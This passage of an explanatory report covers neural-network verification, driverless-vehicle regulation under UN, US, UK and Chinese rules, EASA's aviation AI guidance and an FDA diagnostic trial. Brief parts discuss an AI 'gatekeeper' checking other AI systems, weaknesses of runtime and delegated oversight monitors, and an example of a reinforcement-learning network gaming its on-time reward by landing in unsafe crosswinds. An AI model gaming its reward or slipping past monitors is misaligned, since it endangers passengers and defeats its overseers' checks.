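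The organisers know they lack a good measure of progress. In 2025 they listed benchmarks designed for year-on-year comparison as an idea for the future, and Ladner and colleagues listed it again in 2026. Teams can adjust their tools to problems they have already seen, so a fair measure would need new problems of known difficulty every year, kept secret until the competition.

Progress in 2026 was clearer in what engineers can ask the tools to check. A new version of the competition's specification language can express properties that involve several networks at once, and most tools could already read it. One new benchmark covers adaptive cruise control, which is closer to a real driving hazard than a changed pixel.

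### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, did not exist a year earlier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It finished 3% behind α,β-CROWN on points, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older tool that runs on ordinary processors, which came eleventh.

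This is strong evidence that AI can speed up the building of verification tools, although most of the ideas in Vibecheck came from published research. It combines several known ways of calculating bounds with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". The task also suited an AI system unusually well, because there were thousands of public problems to practise on and a program could check every counterexample. No similar collection of problems exists for deciding what a specification of "pedestrian" should contain.

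AI is also getting better at verifying ordinary software. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs and prove that they meet a formal specification. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, but only 27% in Lean, which is used mainly for mathematical proofs. On the narrower task of verifying Dafny programs, success rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. This could soon make it much easier to verify the conventional parts of a car, such as a fallback controller. But the models started from existing specifications, and perception doesn't have one.

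An AI-written tool also needs checking before anyone relies on it to approve a system. If tools produced proofs that a separate program could check, as Katz and colleagues suggested, it would hardly matter whether a person or an AI wrote the tools.

### How long did it take in aviation?

The history of formal methods for conventional aircraft software gives a rough idea of how long it can take for a theory to reach accepted use. In 1969 Tony Hoare published rules for proving that a program does what its specification requires. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, which calculates ranges for a program's variables much as interval arithmetic does for a neural network. In 2003 Astrée, a tool based on abstract interpretation, analysed the 132,000 lines of the Airbus A340's main flight control software and proved that none could cause a run-time error, such as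 a division by zero. In 2011 RTCA published DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, together with DO-178C.

It took 26 years to get from the Cousots' theory to a proof about an airliner's software, and another eight before the standard included guidance on how developers could get credit for such proofs. The whole process took 42 years, counting from Hoare's work.

Neural network verification may well progress faster. Only nine years have passed since Reluplex, computers are far more powerful, and AI can now do much of the programming. But AI will probably shorten the regulatory stage less than the technical one. The committee writing the aviation standard for machine learning has been working since 2019, and the standard's first issue will still exclude the two most critical levels. Astrée's task was also much easier to specify, because "this program never divides by zero" is an exact requirement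 that applies to every program, and no equally simple requirement exists for a network that detects pedestrians.

### The dispute over near-term guarantees

Some researchers think that strong guarantees could arrive much sooner. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex, proposed a general approach for AI systems with three parts:

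- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof may be about a probability, for example that the chance of harm is very low, and the world model may include uncertainty. In the same year the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. The aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks whether other AI systems' actions are safe in a particular setting, such as an energy network.

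Critics mostly object to the world model. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to symbols, so it guarantees something about the physical world only if the symbols describe that world accurately enough. He doubts that anyone can model complicated physical processes that well or measure their starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles in time.

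The proponents do not need a perfect model. The model can be cautious, and a monitor can switch to a fallback if observations stop matching it. This works when the model involves a few measurable quantities. For example, a braking system can allow for every plausible level of grip, from a dry road to an icy one, and still have a useful guarantee. If the road is more slippery than the model allows, wheel sensors can detect that.

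A busy street is much harder to model cautiously. If the model assumes a pedestrian may step out from behind any parked van at any moment, the car can only crawl. If it rules out some of those movements, somebody has to justify that with data on how people behave, and the guarantee becomes a statistical claim like the ones in the previous section. The model also needs the pedestrians' positions as input, which brings back the perception problem. For cars on public roads, the critics therefore have the stronger case for now. The proponents have a stronger case for narrow systems such as collision avoidance between aircraft, where a few numbers describe most of what matters.

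## What evidence do road regulators require before driverless vehicles may operate?

Regulators are setting rules before verification methods have matured. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for self-driving vehicles, and several countries have written or are writing their own. The UN rules require a safety case supported by tests, followed by monitoring in service. US federal law requires no safety case, so the states do much of the checking there.

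### The UN rules and their legal force

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules under two treaties, so it adopted two versions of the driverless rules with the same technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty that the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also covers the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

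Regulation No. 185 cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's members on 30 July gives them six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. Early reports suggested a shorter wait, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a period of roughly one month.

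Both versions cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain. These include Level 3 systems, which drive the car in some conditions but need a person to take over when alerted, and Level 4 systems, which need no such person within their domain. Other rules cover aids that a driver must supervise, such as adaptive cruise control.

### What the manufacturer submits

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the January draft in detail. Later changes were mostly to wording and numbering, judging by a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules (*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Regulators also amended the provisions on fallbacks and data recording. The table sets out the main parts.

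| What the manufacturer provides | What it covers | What the authority does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | How the company handles safety during development, production and service | Audits the company's processes |
| Description of the operational design domain | Places, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic | Checks that the evidence matches it |
| Safety case | The hazards, the measures against them, and why the remaining risk is not unreasonable | Reviews the argument and its evidence |
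| Test results | Simulation, track tests and road tests, with reasons to trust the simulator | Judges the test methods and may require more tests |
| Data recorder in the vehicle | Safety-related data in a standard format | Uses the data to investigate events |
| Monitoring in service | How the company will detect, investigate and report problems | Receives the reports |

Under Regulation No. 185, a type-approval authority reviews the safety evidence before anyone may sell the vehicle. Countries that adopt the Global Technical Regulation can designate another assessor.

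The campus shuttle, for example, made 9,990 detections in 10,000 staged encounters. Its maker would have to explain why those encounters resemble the ones on the campus loop, and how it will recheck the network if engineers retrain it. The authority could then run a few encounters of its own. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would allow such confirmatory tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. An assessor could therefore run the shuttle, which is meant only for daylight, at dusk to find out whether it detects that it should stop operating.

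Under a proposal for the guidance from SAE International, if the vehicle crashes during testing, the manufacturer must find the cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must also show, before approval, how it has dealt with the cause. This makes sensible use of a rare event, though there will usually be much less evidence that the repair works than there was for the original fault.

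Nobody has a good way to show that the tests cover enough situations. The European Commission proposed judging coverage by the surroundings, the driving skills involved, the type of scenario and the traffic rules that apply. The Commission acknowledged in a footnote that none of these is a robust measure by itself. Even together, the four would only classify situations that somebody has already thought of.

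### Why there is no fixed driving exam

Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The requirements for driving itself are qualitative. One, quoted by Sidley, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The rules set no maximum crash rate, unlike the aviation guidance, which sets ceilings per flight hour.

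This choice makes sense because passing a set of scenarios is weak evidence that a neural network will handle a new one, and a manufacturer that knows the scenarios in advance can train the network until it passes. A single exam would also suit neither a 20 km/h shuttle nor a motorway lorry very well. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in North America, supported the draft's emphasis on performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements.

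In a survey by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), 59% of adults strongly supported a "vision test" to check whether driverless cars detect people and objects as well as a human driver does, and another 20% somewhat supported it. However, a car could pass such a test and still miss a pedestrian with an umbrella.

Even so, a short exam could help regulators reject bad systems. A car that hits a dummy pedestrian in good light is not ready, whatever the manufacturer argues in its safety case, and regulators can see that without a complete specification of "pedestrian". The EU's type-approval rules already combine performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's documentation because, according to the text on EUR-Lex, driving systems are too complex for tests alone.

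### How safe is a competent and careful driver?

The main benchmark in the UN rules requires a driverless system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports accepts this benchmark as a foundation but considers it insufficient without objective criteria, because manufacturers and regulators could not otherwise tell whether a system meets it.

This objection is difficult to answer. Suppose a car has 2.5 injury crashes per million miles. That is about a third fewer than the average human rate of 3.77 in Waymo's comparison. Nobody has a measured figure for competent and careful drivers, but suppose they crash half as often as the average, or about 1.9 times per million miles. The same car then has about a third more crashes than the benchmark allows. A car with Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 would pass either way, but the choice of benchmark could decide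 the outcome for a car with a higher rate.

Regulators let manufacturers choose how to assess their systems. Under a proposed passage of guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, each company would explain how it applies the general concept of a careful driver. It could compare its system with a model of a reference driver, judge whether the system behaves as a good driver would, or combine the two. The passage does not treat any approach as better. A company could therefore choose the approach that makes its car look best, and the assessor would have to detect this.

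The guidance is just as flexible about the amount of testing. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed removing references to statistical methods and numbers of participants from the explanation of what counts as "sufficient" testing of a fallback. Another proposal encourages manufacturers to provide calculations for the number of people they choose for tests, but neither proposal sets a minimum.

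Definitions can be as hard to agree on as numbers. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question, although the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

The rules specify so little that much depends on the assessor. Approval in one country is valid in the others that apply the regulation. This mutual recognition avoids repeating the same work in every country, but a weak review in one country can put a car on the roads of another, and a manufacturer could seek out the least demanding authority. In January 2026, Switzerland's representative asked whether the provision on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive another country's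 approval. The UK's representative replied that it applied only to those that grant approval. The drafting group plans to review mutual recognition in future work.

Even with a fixed threshold, somebody would still have to judge whether the evidence shows that the car meets it. For deaths, gathering that evidence would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. But a published threshold for more common outcomes, such as injury crashes, would at least let outsiders see whether two authorities apply the same standard. Regulators could set one for staged deployment without claiming that a car that meets it is safe in every respect.

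### What the rules leave until after approval

Under the UN rules, oversight continues after approval. Manufacturers must report critical events quickly and wider trends at regular intervals. Because crashes are so infrequent, regulators would also like earlier warning signs, such as near misses.

The European Commission presented research on such signs in October 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of ordinary people driving, to test how well different measures distinguish crashes from normal driving. They scored each measure by the area under the curve, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Guessing would score 50%. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 88%, and the time left before a collision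 scored 83%.

Those scores are good enough to follow a trend across a fleet but not to judge single events, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms would be false. The crashes also involved human-driven cars, and a driverless car may fail in other ways, such as keeping a perfect distance from the vehicle ahead but not seeing a pedestrian.

Some technical questions also remain open. Japan has asked the UN group to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. According to Japan's paper, investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident because they can see little of how such a model reaches a decision. These systems also make some closed-loop analysis harder. The taxiing study by Păsăreanu and colleagues relied on the network passing estimates of position and heading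 to a separate controller, and an end-to-end model does not have to produce those estimates.

The drafting group also postponed deciding how large a software update must be before it needs fresh scrutiny. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal addresses a real gap, because a faulty update can reach every car at once, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at the same time.

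### The United States: self-certification and exemptions

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, mostly acts afterwards, by investigating defects and enforcing the standards. No federal safety standard yet covers the driving system of a driverless car, so a company can put its system into an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals without asking NHTSA to approve how the system drives.

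A vehicle built without those controls, however, violates standards that assume a human driver, so its maker needs an exemption to sell it or put it into commercial service. Federal scrutiny before release therefore depends on whether the car has a steering wheel, which has little to do with whether its neural network can recognise a pedestrian.

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains how the exemptions work. NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments, and must find both that the exemption is in the public interest and that the application meets one of four legal grounds. One ground is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption. NHTSA used to set one list of conditions for the vehicle's whole life, which suited driverless cars badly because their software and operating areas keep changing.

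Since June 2025 NHTSA has been able to issue operating authorisations that it can change later. A company might begin with slow vehicles in one district and ask to cover more roads as the system improves. NHTSA can then focus on what the vehicle can do now without guessing what it may do in five years. This is staged deployment, provided that NHTSA demands good evidence before it widens an authorisation. If it widens authorisations mainly because nothing bad has happened yet, the early stages may have been too short to reveal much.

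In July 2026 NHTSA granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. US law limits an exemption of this type to 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months. At 150 miles a day, that many vehicles would cover 137 million miles a year. Human drivers would cause about 1.5 deaths over that distance at the national rate. The cap therefore keeps a bad design from spreading across the country but still permits a large experiment.

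NHTSA also has a quicker exemption procedure for research and demonstrations. Between 2016 and 2025, it used this procedure to exempt more than 460 imported driverless vehicles for over 360 projects in 31 states. In April 2025, it opened the procedure to vehicles built in the United States.

After releasing a vehicle, companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA. In 2025 the agency narrowed this requirement to remove types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the miles driven, whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether remote staff were involved. The mileage matters most, because ten crashes in one million miles is a far worse record than ten in a hundred million.

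Consumer Reports also warns that if the United States adopted safety cases without changing anything else, a manufacturer would write and certify its own case before deploying the car, and it might go unread outside the company until something went wrong. To prevent this, the organisation wants NHTSA or an independent expert to assess the claims. This seems right, since the credibility of a safety case depends on who has tried to find flaws in it.

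### Federal standards still to come

NHTSA has begun work on performance requirements for driving systems, as part of a framework that the US Department of Transportation announced in April 2025. The framework's stated aims are to prioritise safety on public roads, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment. According to Sidley, the department has also described its actions as part of "a race with China to out-innovate".

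Federal law requires US standards to be specific and objective, so NHTSA can't turn "free from unreasonable risk" into a standard and let each company argue its case. It would need measurable requirements of the kind the UN group chose not to set. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, although the text may influence what US officials regard as credible evidence. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft, including on conflicts with existing US standards.

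NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, verification and validation, and driverless deployment. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend it, so the complete document probably won't be published soon. Congress could act sooner by passing the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026 that would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework.

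### California's permits

Until then, US states regulate much of what happens on their roads. California has long required companies to obtain permits in sequence from its Department of Motor Vehicles. A company first tests with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and only then applies to deploy. The rules of April 2026 keep this sequence and also require a safety case. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

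The department's April 2025 draft would also require a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. Fifty thousand miles provides little evidence about injury risk, because an average human driver would have an 83% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. The minimum is more useful for screening out immature systems, because if a car needs help from its safety driver every hundred miles, that will be obvious long before it reaches 50,000.

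A mileage threshold is also much easier for companies with large fleets to meet. Waymo's fleet drives about 50,000 miles every two hours, while a new company with ten cars each covering 100 miles a day would need 50 days. Total mileage doesn't show whether the cars drove through fog, school traffic or roadworks, so the department would learn more from the safety case's account of where they drove.

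### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has a benchmark almost identical to the UN's. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads in Great Britain safer overall. The "careful and competent" standard is higher than average human performance, since an average driver sometimes speeds or looks at a phone, but it has the same measurement problem as the UN benchmark.

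The government has said it plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approval, with the Act adding authorisation, operator licences and supervision of vehicles in use. Ministers still have to write much of the detail in secondary legislation, so manufacturers know the benchmark but not exactly how to show that their cars meet it.

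China has moved towards more detailed requirements. Its representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the national rules would build on the draft Global Technical Regulation with further provisions. China published the resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

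One of the Chinese provisions requires a Level 3 car to bring itself to a low-risk state if its human user does not take over when asked, and to be able to change lanes to do so. This is much easier to test than "drive as safely as a careful person", and it addresses the danger of stopping in a fast lane, although the car still has to detect whether the next lane is free.

### Where formal proof fits

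Sidley, Inside Global Tech and Gardner all name simulation, track tests and road tests as validation methods in their accounts of the UN rules, and none of them mentions formal proof. A manufacturer could still use a proof in its safety case. With a proof like the one for Vin and colleagues' braking controller, the assessor could concentrate on whether the sensors measure the distance correctly. Regulators who want manufacturers to adopt formal proofs could ask for them where a precise specification exists, as it does for many fallback controllers, before anyone can prove that a network recognises pedestrians.

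| Rules | What the company must show before release | What it may show afterwards | Who can stop operation | Is formal proof required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An audited safety management system, a safety case and credible tests | How the system performs in service | The authority that granted approval | Not among the evidence that published accounts describe |
| US federal rules | Compliance with vehicle standards, certified by the manufacturer, or grounds for an exemption | How safely the system drives, through crash reports and defect investigations | NHTSA, through its defect powers or the terms of an exemption | No |
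| California | A safety case and experience from each testing stage | How the fleet performs under its permit | The Department of Motor Vehicles | No |
| UK Act of 2024 | Safety in line with the "careful and competent" benchmark, with details still to come | Continued safety in use | The government, by suspending or withdrawing authorisation | Not in the Act |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Compliance with the standard, for new types from July 2027 | Compliance of existing types, by July 2028 | National vehicle regulators | None known |

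## How do aviation, medicine and defence decide?

Makers of aircraft, medical devices and weapons also want to use learned components that nobody can prove correct. European aviation limits how much harm the failure of such a component may cause. In medicine, US regulators approved a self-contained diagnostic system after a trial with 900 participants. The US military requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before it builds or fields them.

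### How much authority the machine has

The European regulator EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they take over from a person. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) describes Levels 1 to 3, each split in two. A paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) also lists a Level 0. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
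|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it | Filtering sensor data |
| 1A | Adds to what the person perceives | Decides and acts | Highlighting nearby aircraft on a display |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Decides and acts | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Oversees and can override | Taxiing along a cleared route |
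| 2B | Shares a goal and redivides the work as things change | Oversees and can override | Managing speed while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors from a distance and can step in | A delivery drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Takes no part | The same drone without a supervisor |

A system with more authority is not necessarily more dangerous. Collision-avoidance advice is only Level 1B, but a pilot may have only seconds to follow it, and wrong advice could kill everyone on board. A Level 3 drone that photographs crops in a field with no people in it might never hurt anyone.

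EASA adjusts the evidence it expects to the system's level and to how serious a failure would be. Every applicant has to describe who will use the system, for what and in which conditions, including what happens when it performs badly, and has to assess safety, security and ethics in full. The two factors determine how thoroughly applicants must address how developers built the learned component, how people interact with it and how the design limits any leftover risk.

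The same idea applies to AI tools that organisations use on the ground. Suppose a network looks for cracks in X-ray images of aircraft parts. If an inspector examines every image, the network may not need its own approval. If the inspector examines only the images the network flags, a part with a missed crack could return to service, and EASA would want the tool qualified to a standard that matches the risk.

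A human overseer doesn't automatically lower the risk. EASA warns authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The overseer needs training, timely alerts and a workable way to take over.

### Where Issue 02 stops

EASA said that, for the time being, it would not accept any learned components in the most dangerous functions, because nobody yet had a way to meet some of its objectives for those functions.

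| Kind of learning | Most critical airborne software accepted at first | Most critical air traffic software accepted at first |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (from labelled examples) | Level C | SWAL 3 |
| Unsupervised (from unlabelled data) | Level D | SWAL 4 |
| Reinforcement (by trial, error and reward) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Any learning that continues in service | Not covered | Not covered |

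SWAL (software assurance level) is the air traffic equivalent of aviation's lettered software levels, and SWAL 1 is the strictest. The first row excludes supervised learning from software at Level A, where failures are catastrophic, and Level B, where they are hazardous.

EASA also closed a possible way around the limit. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes assign a part a lower level because an independent part protects against the same failure. Issue 02 allows no such reduction inside a learned component, so a developer can't split a Level B function between two neural networks that check each other and classify each as Level C. This is sensible because two networks trained on similar images may miss the same object.

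Testing could supply some of the missing evidence at Level C. A hundred airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could complete the 300,000 failure-free hours needed for major failures in one year. For hazardous failures, the same fleet would need a century. EASA says it set the limit because accepted methods are lacking, but operating experience probably won't make up for that lack at Level B any time soon.

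### Learning assurance, step by step

Regulators approve conventional software based on the chain from requirements to code to tests. For learned components, EASA adds to this learning assurance, a planned process meant to give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning. The component must then perform as required, including on new data and under disturbances.

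Engineers draw the conventional process as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. Engineers develop and test the model in the first V, then install it on the aircraft's hardware and test it again in the second.

One example is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight from measurements such as engine torque, speed and air temperature. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a real one in development, but the details here are invented.

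1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operational design domain. The estimate might have to be within 2% of the true weight over stated ranges of altitude, temperature and speed. These ranges can depend on one another, since a helicopter can't lift as much in thin mountain air.
2. They collect data and check that it is correct and covers the whole domain. If every recorded flight took place in summer, they need winter flights too. They divide the data into separate sets for training, for comparing versions and for the final test. If readings from one flight end up in both the training set and the test set, the test will be too easy.
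3. They choose a type of network and a training method, record the reasons, and train it.
4. They run the trained network on the test set to see whether it stays within 2%, and add sensor noise to see whether the estimate jumps. They also have to argue that it will do as well on flights nobody has recorded.
5. They convert the network to run on the helicopter's computer, which may store the weights with fewer digits.
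6. They repeat the tests on that computer, connect it to the other equipment, and check the result against the original requirements.

Once the helicopter is in service, its operator keeps recording data and watches for a drop in performance.

Step 4 is the weak point. EASA's MLEAP project found that the mathematical limits on errors with new data are mostly useless for large networks, so the argument rests on how well the data covers the domain. Weight is a favourable case because engineers can get the right answer for every reading by weighing the helicopter before take-off and subtracting the fuel it burns. They can also list the combinations of measurements the data should cover, which nobody can do for photographs of a street. If five measurements matter and they divide each into four bands, they can check which of the 1,024 combinations have no data.

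Step 5 can also introduce faults. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for running neural networks, certification will probably require verifiable proof that the translated program still computes what the trained model did. Conventional software methods suit this step well because the trained model provides an exact answer to compare with the program's output.

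### From guidance to rules

EASA has opened the subject in stages, starting with systems that only assist people.

| Date | Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | First Concept Paper | Level 1 | Guidance |
| March 2024 | Concept Paper Issue 02 | Levels 1 and 2, supervised and some unsupervised learning | Guidance |
| November 2025 | NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them | Proposed rules |
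| June 2026 | Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft guidance |

EASA publishes draft rules for comment as notices of proposed amendment (NPAs). NPA 2025-07 responds to the EU's AI Act and, according to EASA, should maintain the current level of safety. It would turn much of the guidance into requirements, but its general framework still has to be connected to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace, a trade website, reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to do this. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA had closed comments on the first proposal in March but had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

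Certification projects are going ahead without finished rules. EASA's 2023 AI roadmap explains that the agency applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements it writes for one design when the general rules don't fit. This lets EASA learn from real applications before it sets general rules, but it also makes the first approvals hard to predict. In October 2024 EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the framework made it possible to certify a first Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later gave early 2026 as a possible date for a system that detects other aircraft.

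The proposed rules keep the main restrictions. In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the rules deliberately limit how critical an AI system can be at first and bar safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers would instead retrain a network on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects in the same article to any rule that gives AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers a system unsuitable if nobody can understand or track its decisions. Taken literally, that standard would exclude almost every neural network, including those whose failure would be only a minor nuisance. The objection to operational authority is stronger, because Level 2 systems act on their own while a pilot oversees them, and a pilot who has watched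 a system work perfectly for hundreds of hours may be slow to notice when it goes wrong.

Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A approvals before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. Even if those dates are wrong, the gap between published guidance and approved aircraft could be long.

### What Issue 03 asks of the most autonomous systems

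Proposed Issue 03 is the first of these documents to cover systems that operate while the human user is remote or absent. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August, so it may still change.

Covering reinforcement learning requires a different kind of evidence, because a network trained this way has no set of labelled examples for an assessor to inspect. It is trained in an environment, usually a simulator, where it receives rewards for good results. The developer has to show that the training scenarios were realistic and varied enough, and that the rewards encouraged the intended behaviour. For instance, a network rewarded for landing on time might learn to land in crosswinds that a careful pilot would avoid.

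*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the draft, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert, while in delegated oversight an independent technical system does the monitoring. Both are meant to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight, although delegated oversight has no human watching at the time.

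These arrangements share the weaknesses of runtime monitors. A drone flying at 250 km/h covers about 700 metres in the ten seconds a remote supervisor might need to understand an alert. If delegated oversight relies on the same kind of camera as the system it monitors, fog can obscure the view of both.

According to the essay, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. It aims to limit the uncertainty by defining the operating conditions precisely, and treats that definition as a substitute for tracing each output to a requirement. The substitute is limited because a record that the aircraft was inside its declared conditions shows only that the network was working in circumstances its developers had planned for, not that its output was correct.

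One proposal in the draft is to give developers credit for a net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally considered only the accidents a system might cause. Under the draft, a developer who showed that a terrain-warning network would prevent nine accidents for each one it caused could lower the required assurance level by one step, with the agreement of a special EASA board. According to the essay, this credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set minimum.

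This departs from Issue 02, which allowed no reductions inside learned components. There is a good argument for the change, since rejecting a system that prevents far more accidents than it causes also leads to deaths. But the nine prevented accidents are an estimate of what would have happened without the system, and the developer has a strong incentive to make that estimate high.

The draft offers shadow operations as one way to gather better evidence. The system runs during real flights without controlling anything, and engineers compare its outputs with what the crew did. A hundred airliners could collect 300,000 hours of data this way in a year at no risk to passengers. However, because the crew steers the aircraft, the data can't show what would have followed from the system's own decisions. If the system would have turned left and the crew turned right, nobody learns what the system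 would have done after turning left. Shadow operations therefore suit warning systems much better than systems that fly the aircraft.

### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods and doesn't contain detailed objectives like EASA's. Its main distinction is between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA intends to begin with fixed systems in low-risk uses and extend its methods as it gains experience. It also applies a "safety continuum", expecting more assurance for an airliner than for a small private aircraft, so learned components could appear in small aircraft first.

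The FAA tells engineers to avoid describing AI as if it were a person, because this can blur who is responsible. EASA's terms "teaming" and "collaboration" come close to what the FAA warns against, though EASA keeps the human user accountable at Levels 1 and 2.

Both regulators look to industry standards for the detailed methods. The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is still a draft. It uses the same W-shaped process as EASA's guidance and builds on DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware. The chip paper predicts that EASA will recognise it as a means of compliance, so developers could follow it to show that a component meets the rules. In the meantime, developers are working from drafts. The helicopter paper of August 2026 cites the standard's 2025 consultation draft and EASA's Issue 02.

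### A medical system approved on a trial

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness. It was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months, without a doctor having to interpret the images first.

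Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) reported the pivotal trial, the main study behind the decision. They recruited 900 people from ten primary care sites who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. Experts at an independent centre determined the correct diagnoses by grading more detailed images of the same eyes, taken by specialist photographers.

Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the system detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. Those counts give a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) of 87.4% and a specificity (the share of other patients cleared) of 89.5%. The published results differ slightly because the researchers deliberately recruited more high-risk patients partway through and corrected for this.

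| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% |

The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the target, so the true figure could be a little under 85%. The system also gave no result for about 4% of participants because the photographs weren't good enough.

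At these rates, if a clinic screened 1,000 patients and 100 had the disease, the system would refer 87 of those 100 and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 healthy patients, so nearly half of the people it sent to a specialist wouldn't need to go.

### Why a trial was enough

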